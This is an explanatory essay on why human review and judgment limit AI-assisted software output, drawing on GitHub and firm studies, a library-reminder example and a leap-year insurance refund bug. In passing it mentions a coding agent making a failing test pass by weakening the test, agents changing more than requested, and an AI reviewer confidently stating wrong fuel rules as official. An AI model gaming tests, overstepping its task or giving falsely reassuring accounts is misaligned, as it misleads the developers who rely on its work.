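# Human judgment as the limit on AI-assisted software development

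## From writing code to judging it

For most of the history of software development, a large part of the work was typing instructions in a programming language and finding out why they failed. Coding agents now do much of the typing. These are AI systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, that edit files, run commands and tests, and carry out a programming task over many steps. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, check whether the agent's code does it, and choose whether to release it to users.

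### One feature, from request to release

In an invented but ordinary case, a public library runs a website for its members. One member complains that she keeps getting fined and asks whether the site could remind her when her books are due.

A developer on the library's team records the request as an issue, an entry in the project's shared list of things to fix or build. Colleagues discuss it there and agree on a specification, a statement of what the software must do that is precise enough to check code against. They write, "For every book still on loan, email the borrower three days before the due date." The team has already made choices that the member never mentioned, such as sending an email rather than a text message, and sending it three days ahead rather than one.

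Then the developer writes the code. The website's files live in a repository, which also keeps the history of every change to them. The developer works on a branch, a separate line of work on the same files, to avoid disturbing colleagues, and saves progress in commits, small bundles of related changes that anyone can later reverse. The developer also writes tests, short programs that run the new code on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. One test here simulates a 21-day book loan starting on the 1st of the month and checks that the email goes out on the 19th.

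When the feature seems finished, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that needs approval before it takes effect. In code review, someone other than the author inspects the change and approves it, rejects it or asks for alterations. The merge then makes the approved code part of the main version that everybody works from. Some days later the team packages that version as a release, with a version number and a list of changes, and installs it on the library's servers, where it must be running before the member can get her email.

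The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) arrange these steps as a hierarchy in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and commits make up pull requests. Whole projects and their releases are at the top. Each step up takes additional effort for review, coordination and design. The hierarchy is useful for classifying AI tools because each generation has reached a higher level than the last.

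### Three generations of tools

The first widely adopted tool was GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete launched in June 2022. As developers typed, Copilot suggested the next stretch of code, which they accepted or ignored. Demirer and colleagues cite earlier field experiments in which productivity rose by roughly 26%. The job hardly changed in kind. Developers judged each suggestion seconds after it appeared, with the purpose of the line still in mind, and they still did all the work above the level of the line themselves. Chatbots such as ChatGPT soon offered longer passages of code, which people copied and pasted into their files.

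From early 2025, developers could hand AI a whole task instead of a line of code. They describe what they want in a prompt, and an agent looks through the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when something fails. The developer watches, reviews intermediate results, approves edits and is responsible for fitting them into the codebase. Demirer and colleagues call these "sync" agents because human and machine work at the same time.

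"Async" agents work alone. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one that starts work when a developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent runs on a remote machine, where it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who can ask for revisions or merge the changes. In the library's case, the developer might assign the reminder issue before lunch and come back to a finished proposal whose code no one has read yet.

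| Generation | What the tool produces | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, from 2022 | Suggested lines | Accepting or refusing each suggestion, and all the work above the level of the line |
| Agents under live supervision, from early 2025 | Lines and whole files, with some help in summarising changes | Directing and correcting the agent, approving its edits, preparing the pull request, review, merge and release |
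| Agents that work alone, from May 2025 | Everything up to and including the pull request | Setting the task, judging the finished pull request, merge and release |

The last two rows overlap in practice. Claude Code and Codex can both work either way, and a developer may go back and forth with the agent on a small task and leave it alone with a bigger one on the same day. The rows differ in how large the task is and how closely anyone watches the agent.

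Supervision also involves more than reading code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, distinguishes reviewing an agent's code from approving its actions. An agent may stop partway through a task to request permission to run a command or open a file. A command can delete data and a file can contain passwords, and the code that the reviewer later sees may show no trace of either. The surveyed developers also stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task, picked an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested. Most of these interventions concern intent, since a developer has to know what the task was to notice that an agent has misunderstood it.

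Demirer and colleagues use the term "partial automation" for a stage of work in which AI generates the output and a person reviews it. In their model, the usable output of such a stage is whichever is smaller, the amount the AI produces or the amount the person has time to review, so unreviewed output doesn't count. This is a strong assumption, since a team can merge code that nobody has read. The model also assumes that a developer either produces or reviews at any given stage, but never does both, because people typically use these tools in one mode at a time. Still, the model describes how developers' time has shifted from producing work to reviewing it.

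*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 37% of respondents used AI agents at work daily in April 2026, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey. The comparison is rough because the April survey was smaller, and because respondents to the annual surveys choose to take part and frequent users of the site are more likely to see the invitation (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026). JetBrains (2026), a maker of programming tools, classes about 23% of developers as manual coders, who still write most of their code by hand and use AI only some of the time.

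### Three questions about generated code

Suppose the agent has submitted its pull request for the library's reminders, with tidy code and passing tests. The developer who has to approve it must answer three questions, and answering one doesn't help answer the others.

**Is this what users need?** The member wanted to stop paying fines. Suppose the library lets people renew a book only in the last two days of a loan. The reminder arrives three days before the due date, so when she clicks "renew", the site rejects the request. She forgets about it, and a week later she owes money again. The code meets its specification, but the specification was wrong. Validation means checking that what a team has specified is what users need. It requires knowledge that is mostly outside the code: why the member wrote in, what the renewal rule is, and what people do when a button does not work.

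**Does it work?** The specification covers books still on loan. Suppose the agent's code never checks whether a book has been returned, so a member who returned hers early still gets a reminder. The test described above would not catch this, because its imaginary book stays out for the full 21 days. Checking that code does what its specification says is called verification. Machines can help more directly with this question than with the other two, because a test is a piece of specification that a computer can run. Agents run tests as they work, but a passing test is evidence only about the cases somebody thought to include.

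**Can people maintain it and safely change it later?** The website already has a function that works out due dates. Suppose the agent doesn't use it and writes the 21-day rule again in a new file. The code works at first, but next year the library extends loans to 28 days, a developer changes the rule in the one place she knows about, and members start getting reminders to return their books a week early. Neither of the other checks would have found a fault on the day of the merge, because there was nothing yet for a user to notice. To catch the problem, the reviewer needed some familiarity with the rest of the codebase and comprehension, which is the ability to say what a piece of code contains, what it does and what it would do if somebody changed it.

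Verification and validation therefore cover the first two questions well but the third poorly. A team can verify maintainability if the specification includes it ("use the existing due-date function"), but only if someone foresaw the problem. The same limit applies to any behaviour the specification omits. If it doesn't cover invalid email addresses, the developer has nothing to verify the code against and has to ask again what users need.

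In *Agentic Code Review*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) states the main distinction more plainly, as one between whether a change is the right one to build and whether its code is correct. He also argues that how much checking a change deserves depends on what happens if it breaks, how long the code will stay in use and how many people have to understand it. Maintenance barely matters for a prototype that its only author will throw away next week, but it may matter more than anything else about a change to a ten-year-old system with a large team. Two developers working in such different circumstances can therefore both be right when they give opposite verdicts on identical code.

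### Discernment as a named skill

The ability to answer such questions has many names, including "taste" and "engineering judgment." The term "discernment" comes from the field of education. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) defines it as "accurately assessing the usefulness of AI outputs and behaviours." Rick Dakan is a professor of creative technologies at Ringling College of Art and Design, and Joseph Feller is a professor of information systems at University College Cork. They have built free courses on the framework with Anthropic. The framework applies to any kind of work with AI, and its four competencies are discernment, delegation (deciding which work to give to AI), description (telling the AI what one wants) and diligence (taking responsibility for what one does with the result).

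The glossary for Anthropic's *AI Fluency* courses has a longer definition of discernment, "thoughtfully and critically evaluating AI outputs, processes, behaviors and interactions", and divides it into three kinds. Product discernment means evaluating the output, in this case the code. Process discernment means evaluating how the AI produced it; a developer might find, for example, that an agent made a failing test pass by weakening the test. Performance discernment means evaluating how the AI behaves in the exchange, including whether the way it communicates suits the user.

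The longer definition describes an activity, while the shorter one describes success at it. A reviewer who reads every line carefully and then approves the faulty reminder code has evaluated it thoughtfully but has not assessed it accurately. The difference matters for software because the website's users care whether the assessment was accurate.

Here, discernment means the human judgment of what software should do and whether generated code does it well enough to use. This definition mostly leaves out an agent's conversational manner, which Dakan and Feller include, but it covers understanding one's goals, which they place under delegation, and vouching for the output, which they place under diligence. Their separation makes sense in a course that has to teach one thing at a time, but these tasks are harder to separate when reviewing a pull request. For example, a reviewer cannot tell that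 three days is the wrong interval for a reminder without knowing why the member asked for it. The definition includes "well enough" because a developer could always run another check, and deciding to stop is also a judgment.

### The claim

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of the 14,304 people who answered a question about trust said that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% said that they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. If developers work this way, the amount of AI-generated code they are prepared to use depends on how much can be checked.

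The stronger claim to test is that human judgment now limits how much good software gets made. Osmani identifies the constraint as the one step that did not get faster, a person becoming confident that a change is right. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose far more than releases among developers who adopted AI tools. But the claim is about good software, and a team can always ship more by judging less, so a rise in releases would not by itself refute the claim, nor would a fall confirm it.

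Two product builders writing for O'Reilly, a technical publisher, argue instead that the bottleneck has not moved much, because the speed of writing code was never the limit. Product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, legal compliance, infrastructure and release procedures held software up before AI, and faster coding just adds to the half-finished work waiting on them. This account partly agrees with the view that judgment is the limit, since product decisions and design reviews are forms of judgment. Infrastructure and compliance mostly are not, and if they turn out to be what causes the delays, better judgment would do little to speed up releases.

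The claim would also be wrong if AI systems could take over judging code as they took over writing it, or if software now goes unused simply because people don't want more of it. It could become more true over time if developers who no longer write code gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.

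## Why faster code generation makes human review the limit

The argument that judgment limits software output applies an older idea from economics. When a product passes through several stages, speeding up one helps only until the next runs out of capacity. Michael Kremer formalized this idea in 1993, and Charles Jones returned to it in 2011 under the name "weak links". Suppose the developer at the library used to write five pull requests a week, and her colleague has time to review six. If a coding agent now writes twenty, the library gets four times as much code but only six reviewed changes a week, 20% more than before.

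The cut-off is less sharp in real teams, because colleagues can make time for more reviews and some changes need less checking than others. Finding out how much of the extra code is released therefore requires measurement. Two groups of economists measured this in 2026, one using activity records from GitHub, the largest website for hosting software projects, and the other using internal records from several hundred firms.

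### A model of production in stages

Demirer and colleagues start from the six layers of their hierarchy, which run from lines of code up to releases. At each layer, the useful work that goes in is

e = Bp + min(a, φh)

The term Bp is the work that the developer does directly. She spends p hours on it, and B is the factor by which AI multiplies her productivity, so B is 1 without AI and 1.5 if autocomplete makes her 50% more productive. The other term counts AI output only up to what a person reviews. It is the smaller ("min") of a, the AI's output, and φh, where h is the hours of review and φ (phi) is the amount of output that one hour of review can clear.

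At the library, the agent writes twenty pull requests a week, so a is 20. The colleague has three hours for review and clears two pull requests an hour, so φh is 6 and the library gets only six reviewed pull requests a week. If the agent doubles its output to forty, the library still gets six. If the agent writes cleaner code that takes half as long to check, φ doubles to 4 and the library gets twelve. Once review is the limit, a better agent helps only by producing work that needs less checking. If nobody needs to review anything, φ is infinite and the human limit disappears from that layer.

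The model then links the layers. Each one combines the output of the layer below with the useful work done at its own level: a pull request needs code, and it also needs someone to assemble, describe and check it. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one layer by A while the effort available at the next stays the same. The output of the next layer then grows by the factor

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

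Theta (θ) measures how much a layer's output depends on what it receives from the layer below. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code raises the next layer's output by about 0.5%. Sigma (σ) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can replace scarce effort. At σ = 0, code can't replace effort at all, and the two are needed in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory. Above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for missing effort. Rho (ρ) is σ rewritten to keep the formula short.

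Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If, for illustration, θ is 0.5 and the amount of code doubles, so that A is 2, then A^ρ is 2^−3, or 1/8. The bracket is 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so twice as much code raises the next layer by 21%. As the supply of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and the result approaches 1.26. Unlimited code would therefore raise the next layer by only 26%, and the first doubling provides most of that gain.

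| Elasticity of substitution (σ), with θ = 0.5 | Gain in the next layer from twice as much code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | No ceiling |
| 2 | 46% | No ceiling |

The value of σ makes a moderate difference when the amount of code doubles and an enormous one when code becomes nearly free, because there is a ceiling on output only if σ is below 1. The weak-link argument is in effect the claim that σ is below 1.

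### What happened on GitHub

Developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan. To find out what effect those gains had, Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They determined when each developer adopted an AI tool, using confidential usage records from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, and traces in public code, such as a configuration file that Claude Code reads.

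They then ran a matched event study, which compared each adopter with a similar person before and after the adoption date. For example, a developer who started using an agent on 10 June 2025 would be matched with someone who never adopted the tool but opened a pull request on 10 June 2024. The match had to be active that day because people often take up a new tool when they are about to be busy. Choosing matches from a year earlier kept out developers who were secretly using AI too. The researchers followed each pair from eleven weeks before adoption to thirty weeks after it, and measured every developer against their own earlier average.

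The table gives their estimates for weeks 21 to 30, after the initial burst of experimenting had died down. The second column of numbers is what the formula above predicts for autocomplete, based on the measured rise in lines of code.

| Layer | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents under live supervision, measured | Agents that work alone, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | (starting point) | +741% | +658% |
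| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +19% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | Not measured |

Adding up the effects of the three generations of tools gives about 180% more commits and 30% more releases. The release total includes only autocomplete and supervised agents, since agents that work alone cannot publish a release. The 180% figure combines results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole increase.

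These are also averages of individual percentages, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. This matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained the most, with supervised agents raising their commits by 217%, compared with 62% for the most active quarter.

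The predictions in the table use θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the values that best fit the autocomplete results. With these values, doubling the code raises the next layer by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by 59%. Code passes through five layers before it reaches users, and the gain shrinks at each one. Applying the formula five times shows that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.4%. Autocomplete, which increased lines of code by 228%, had already achieved nearly all of that gain. By the same formula, a tool that raised the number of finished pull requests by 50% would raise releases by 18%, nearly twice as much as unlimited code would, because only two layers would remain above it.

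Releases rose 20% with agents, more than with autocomplete and about twice the maximum the model predicts for a tool that only writes lines. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help at the higher layers, for example by summarising changes or preparing whole pull requests, and that the bottleneck is moving to higher layers as tools improve. The gain varied by agent. Releases rose 29% among adopters of Claude Code, while the estimates for GitHub's own supervised agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

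The formula fits the autocomplete data well, but the fit adjusts two numbers to match five measurements and assumes that both numbers are the same at every layer. Demirer and colleagues call the production function highly stylised and treat the result as suggestive. They also had to hold human effort fixed when deriving the formula, although developers using an agent would presumably spend less time typing and more time checking.

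With autocomplete, most of the loss occurs before formal code review. The gain is already down to 11% when developers open their pull requests, and it barely falls after that. Review starts only once a pull request is open, so it cannot explain the earlier loss. Demirer and colleagues also rule out wordy AI code as the explanation, since with autocomplete the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The early loss more likely comes from work developers do before anyone else sees the code, such as testing it, fixing it and fitting it into a coherent change. With supervised agents, however, pull requests rose 65% and releases only 20%, so a large part of the gain was lost after developers had submitted their work.

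The GitHub data cannot show whether reviewers were responsible for that. The data include only commits on a project's main branch, which had already passed any review the project required, and many public projects require none. Counting releases also ignores their size, so a team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much goes into each one. The release figures also describe a much smaller group, because the researchers had to drop anyone who had published no release in the weeks before adoption. For GitHub's autonomous agent, the estimate for commits covers 57,377 adopters, while the estimate for human-driven releases covers 7,335.

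### What happened inside firms

In January 2026, engineering directors began saying that the bottleneck was moving from coding to review, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, could check this more directly than anyone using public data because their records come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. Jellyfish combines its customers' GitHub activity with staff lists, calendars, AI tool usage and entries from the task tracker Jira. The company checked the manuscript for proprietary information but did not review its scientific content.

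The two economists measured finished work by resolved Jira issues, a better measure than a count of releases. A team marks an issue, such as "remind borrowers before the due date", as resolved once the code is running for users. Ten small changes that produce one working reminder therefore count as one resolved issue.

Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. In a simplified example, one firm adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a week to 140 by the summer, while another, which will not adopt them until September, goes from 100 to 105. The researchers would take the second firm's increase of 5 as what would have happened anyway and attribute the other 35 to the agents. This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, is valid only if pull requests at the two firms would have followed similar trends without the agents. Chen and Stratton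 argue that they would have, because the timing of adoption depends heavily on how long legal approval, security checks and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing.

The economists have revised the paper more than once, and its sample and results have changed. The version of 14 November 2026 covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), a German podcast episode, gives the same sample. The November results below come from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), an essay in a newsletter on software design.

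| After a firm adopts coding agents (November version) | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7%, of borderline statistical significance |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time waiting for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
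| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Finished work rose well under half as much as pull requests did, and changes took more than 50% longer to be approved. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code rather than carry out tasks, had essentially no effect on the number of issues resolved.

The version of 4 August, which Chen and Stratton based on 718 firms and data ending in March, has lower figures throughout. In that version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The rise in resolved issues was too small to distinguish from zero, and the estimates ruled out any increase above 12%. The November estimate of 13.7% is above that limit. The difference could be due to the newer agents in the later data, the extra time firms had to get used to them, or the change in which firms the sample includes. The August version also reports that reviewers sent back a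 larger share of changes for revision, and that issues had not become longer or more complex. If they had, a count of resolved issues would have understated what firms were producing.

The rows about time and the rows about labour measure different things. If the library's developer submits a pull request on Friday afternoon and her colleague approves it on Monday morning after reading it for twenty minutes, approval takes almost three days but only twenty minutes of labour. A longer wait delays the feature but doesn't necessarily mean more work for anyone. Even a small shortage of reviewing time can cause long waits. If eleven pull requests arrive each week and reviewers clear ten, the backlog grows by one every week until somebody finds more time to review or authors submit fewer.

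The labour figures suggest that firms did find more time for review. Review labour rose 43.4% and pull requests rose 35.7%, so if the two estimates have the same base, each pull request received only about 6% more labour. Lines of code rose 44%, so on the same assumption labour per line did not increase. Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded to AI by reviewing code more thoroughly. The rise in comments supports this, but these figures suggest that nearly all the additional labour went to reviewing the additional code.

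A firm cannot easily solve the problem by assigning more people to review. In 82.8% of reviews in the November data, the reviewer already knew the code. That knowledge takes time to acquire, so the number of people who can review a given part of the system depends on how many have already worked on it. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI reviewers, people still did most of the reviewing and wrote most of the comments.

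### Other explanations for the shortfall

In both studies, much of the gain in code disappears before it becomes finished software. The claim that human review limits output is a further inference, and it is partly built into the model. The expression min(a, φh) gives unreviewed output a value of zero, so review must become the limit once there is enough code. Data that fit the rest of the formula don't confirm this part, because a shortage of testers or product managers would make gains shrink from layer to layer in much the same way.

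The assumption is reasonable for large firms. In Platform Engineering's *AI benchmarks what Jellyfish learned from analyzing 20 million PRs* (2026), Nicholas Arcolano of Jellyfish said that no company in Jellyfish's data let agents send code straight to users. But requiring approval doesn't ensure that the reviewer understands the code. A hurried colleague can approve the library's reminder feature in ten seconds, and the model can represent this only as a very high φ, as if the code had needed almost no checking. Unread code may be perfectly useful for a prototype or a personal project. The limit therefore applies where mistakes are serious enough that people insist on reading the code, and it is partly their choice.

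Neither study was an experiment, because the developers and firms chose when to adopt AI. To estimate the resulting bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, showed a burst of activity that soon faded. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, were still making 23% more commits months later. Docker may have made them more productive, so 23% is a rough upper bound on the bias, far below the 109% for supervised agents. The bias is harder to estimate for firms, because a company that buys coding agents may also reorganise its teams or change its deadlines in the same quarter, and either could slow review. Randomised trials avoid these problems, but they have tended to measure coding tasks rather than what happens to the code afterwards, and their results conflict. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial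 in which AI tools lowered experienced developers' productivity by 19%.

Even if agents did cause the longer reviews, they could have done so in several ways. When more pull requests are in the queue, each waits longer, even if the code is no worse. If the drafts are worse, reviewers leave more comments and send more drafts back. A firm may also respond to AI by tightening its rules. One of the 21 engineers whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code. Such a rule lengthens the wait for every AI-generated change, good or bad, because fewer people can approve it.

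The figures suggest a mixture of causes. Higher volume and stricter rules could explain the longer waits equally well. The additional comments and revisions are stronger evidence of worse drafts, especially since pull requests had grown by only about 6% in lines of code, too little to account for 38.6% more comments. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI raises the quantity of code and can lower its quality. A firm's best response depends on how much each cause contributes. Better agents would fix the problem with drafts but could increase the volume further, and a rule about senior approval would keep causing delays until someone repealed it.

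Some code may never reach a human reviewer. Most teams use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests the software whenever someone proposes a change. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites an analysis of 28 million of these runs by CircleCI, a company that sells the service. The number of runs rose 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch fell 7%, and only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. The 59% figure is not specific to the median team, so the two changes are not strictly comparable. Still, nearly three in ten builds failed for reasons a machine could detect. The code's author may have to work out why and fix the problem, and hiring more reviewers would not speed that up.

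The shortfall may also be temporary. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, asks in *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* whether the loss between code and release is a basic limit of software engineering or a sign that organisations have yet to adapt. The estimates cannot settle this, since they describe firms and developers in the first months after adoption. Demirer and colleagues, whose data end in March 2026, found that the effect of Claude Code on commits jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. Agents have improved a good deal since then.

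In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to almost three times the level in the slower case. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts of what firms will do. They are useful mainly for showing what firms would gain from faster review if review is the constraint.

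Woodruff instead concludes from the study that slow review may be working as a safeguard. A few days earlier, he had claimed that most teams using AI approve changes with little scrutiny and ship software that breaks more often, but he withdrew both claims after reading the November version. More code was arriving and some of it was worse, but developers were receiving no more bug reports than before. He interprets the gap between the 35.7% rise in pull requests and the 13.7% rise in resolved issues as faulty work that reviewers caught and sent back.

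That goes further than the evidence. Some of the gap could be good changes still waiting in the queue, or work split into smaller pieces. Bug reports are also a weak measure of harm, as Woodruff acknowledges, because a trivial display error and a day-long outage count the same, and the paper has no data on outages. He adds that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Neither study could relax review at randomly chosen firms and see whether failures rose along with output, which would show whether review prevents failures or only delays changes.

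If Woodruff is even partly right, time to approval is a poor target, because a manager can shorten it either by making changes easier to understand or by telling reviewers to look less closely. The value of a shorter queue also depends on what is waiting in it. Demirer and colleagues found that app stores were receiving more new apps but total use of new apps had not grown, so at least some of the software that gets through is software hardly anyone wanted.

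## Working out what users need

Faster review doesn't help if the change was the wrong one to make. The library's specification requires a reminder email for every book still on loan, so a member who borrows twelve picture books on a Saturday will get twelve emails on the same morning. Nobody at the library chose this. The specification doesn't cover members with several loans, but the code still has to handle them in some way.

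### What a request leaves out

No request covers every case, partly because the person making it can't tell which facts the programmer lacks. The librarian has known for years that children borrow on their parents' cards, so it doesn't occur to her to mention it. Other requirements are in documents she has never read, such as the library's privacy policy. Some don't exist until after she writes the request, when she sees twelve emails and finds that she dislikes them.

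*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses records of conversations between clients and freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, about jobs that each paid at least $4,000. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients added after their first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, some presumably once the client had something to look at.

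A human developer can fill the gaps in several ways. She can ask whether to send one email or twelve. She may already know the answer because she has worked on library software before or has paid library fines herself. She can also watch a member use the site, and see him click "renew" and give up at an error message he would never have reported. Asking works only if the developer notices the gap and the other person knows the answer, while watching can turn up needs that neither of them would have thought to discuss.

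An agent that has only the written request usually fills the gaps with likely defaults. Most of these are right, and they save people from specifying obvious details, such as that an email should have a subject line. The defaults go wrong where the product differs from typical ones.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to search the logs of 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 27% of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the request had left out something important. One agent that had to add pagination built a page that keeps loading items as the user scrolls, but the developer wanted separate pages to click through. "Pagination" can reasonably mean either. That misreading is easy to notice, but the study could not count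 those that developers missed or didn't complain about.

Slides from UT Austin give an example that is harder to spot. A rate limiter turns requests away when too many arrive at once. If a single request is larger than the limit, it can never get through. The agent's default answer is "denied, try again in five seconds", so any program that relies on the answer will schedule a retry that cannot succeed. The slides recommend having the agent list such cases in a table, without choosing between the options, so that a person can set the policy.

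### A refund worked out on the wrong year

Suppose an insurer asks a coding agent for a function that refunds the unused part of a premium, by the day, when a customer cancels. The insurer's contract is more exact. It sets the daily price at the premium divided by the actual number of days in the policy's term. The agent has not seen the contract, and it writes this:

```python
def refund(premium, cancelled_on, ends_on):
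    unused_days = (ends_on - cancelled_on).days
    return round(premium * unused_days / 365, 2)
```

The code counts the days left, divides by 365, multiplies by the annual premium and rounds to the nearest cent. It is short, the names are clear, and a reviewer can match every line to the request.

The agent also writes a test in which a customer pays $3,650 for a policy from 1 July 2025 to 1 July 2026 and cancels on 1 April 2026, with 91 days left. At $10 a day, the refund should be $910, which is what the function returns. This is also correct under the contract, because this term has 365 days.

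Another customer pays the same premium for a policy from 1 July 2027 to 1 July 2028. Her term includes 29 February 2028, so it has 366 days. She cancels on 1 April 2028, again with 91 days left.

- Under the contract: $3,650 × 91 ÷ 366 = $907.51
- From the code: $3,650 × 91 ÷ 365 = $910.00

The insurer overpays her by $2.49. If she had cancelled on the first day, she would have received $3,660, which is $10 more than she paid.

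The agent could as easily have charged for the days used and refunded the rest. For the tested policy, this gives the same $910 refund, since 274 days used and 91 days left add up to 365. For the later policy, the customer has used 275 days, so the code would charge her $2,750 and refund $900, which is $7.51 too little. The same misunderstanding can cost either the insurer or the customer money, depending on which method the agent chooses, though both methods give the same refund in the year it tested.

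Writing more tests may not help. If the agent adds one for a leap-year policy, it will probably calculate the expected refund the same way the code does and get $910, so the test will pass. The test would expose the error only if someone who had read the contract supplied the correct figure, $907.51.

Code that always divides by 365 can be right at one insurer and wrong at another. Vertafore's *Pro Rata Wheel*, a calculator for cancelled policies, uses a 365-day year even in leap years, according to its documentation. Oracle's *Contract Period Based* describes a method that uses 366 days if the contract period includes 29 February. In an example from Socotra's *Proration and Premium Allocation*, the first half of a $1,000 annual premium is $500.00 when calculated by months and $495.89 when calculated by days. The law doesn't always settle the matter. The Arizona Legislature's *20-1621.07.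 Cancellation and refund of unearned premium* entitles debtors to a refund "on a daily pro rata basis" but doesn't specify the divisor.

Errors of this kind can also take years to appear. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Happy Leap Day* (2024) describes a New Zealand aluminium smelter that shut down abruptly and suffered damage in the first seconds of 31 December 1996, the 366th day of that year.

### Errors that the code doesn't reveal

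*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find mistakes like the insurer's without a specification to check against. The experiments used fifteen short functions, each with one planted bug, and every AI reviewer read each function five times. Five of the bugs were textbook errors, such as mishandling leap years at the turn of a century, and Claude caught all of them every time. The other ten each broke a rule specific to a particular trade, and the table lists five of them.

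| Rule that the code broke | Reviews that caught it |
|---|---|
| Insurance refunds use the actual number of days | 5 of 5 |
| A start-up's share option pool is a percentage of its value before new investment | 4 of 5 |
| Bond markets have their own formula for estimating interest rates between two known points | 0 of 5 |
| Jets and piston aircraft must carry different reserves of fuel | 5 of 20 |
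| A code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis | 0 of 20 |

Detection depended on how much of the rule a reader could infer from the code and whether the model had already learned it. The insurance bug was the easiest of these five to detect because a fixed 365 is a familiar warning sign. A reviewer can flag the number, but someone still has to check the contract to learn whether it is wrong. The interest-rate code had no such warning sign, and all five reviews of it raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the code correct.

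The fuel bug swapped the two reserves, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Google's Gemini caught it in all five reviews. Claude missed it in all five, and each time stated that the swapped figures were the official rule. This was worse than not mentioning the figures, because it would have reassured a developer who was unsure about them.

Zietsman compared the reviewers with executable specifications, which are scenarios of the form "given this situation, when this happens, then this must be the result" that a computer can run against the code. The specifications caught all fifteen bugs, but whoever wrote them knew where the bugs were. The first run of one experiment was accidentally more telling. The comments in the code stated the correct rules, and the reviewer was finding bugs by comparing the code with those comments. Zietsman had to remove the rules to test what the reviewer could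 do without them.

The test sets were tiny, with five functions per experiment. Claude proposed the design and a Claude Code agent ran the tests, although Claude was also one of the models under test. Small clues also affected the results. After Zietsman deleted one unused line that hinted at a bug, Amazon's reviewer caught the bug two times out of five, down from five out of five. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about AI reviewers in general, and newer models probably know more of these published rules. But training on public text won't teach a model what is in one insurer's private contract, so the model has to read the contract or ask.

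### Do agents ask?

Coding agents can ask users questions, and Claude Code, for instance, includes a tool for doing so. Earlier models seldom asked without prompting. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 500 real GitHub issues after an AI model had removed much of the detail, and provided a simulated user who knew the full version. The agents asked questions only when instructed to. When they did ask, their success rate was up to 74% higher than without questions.

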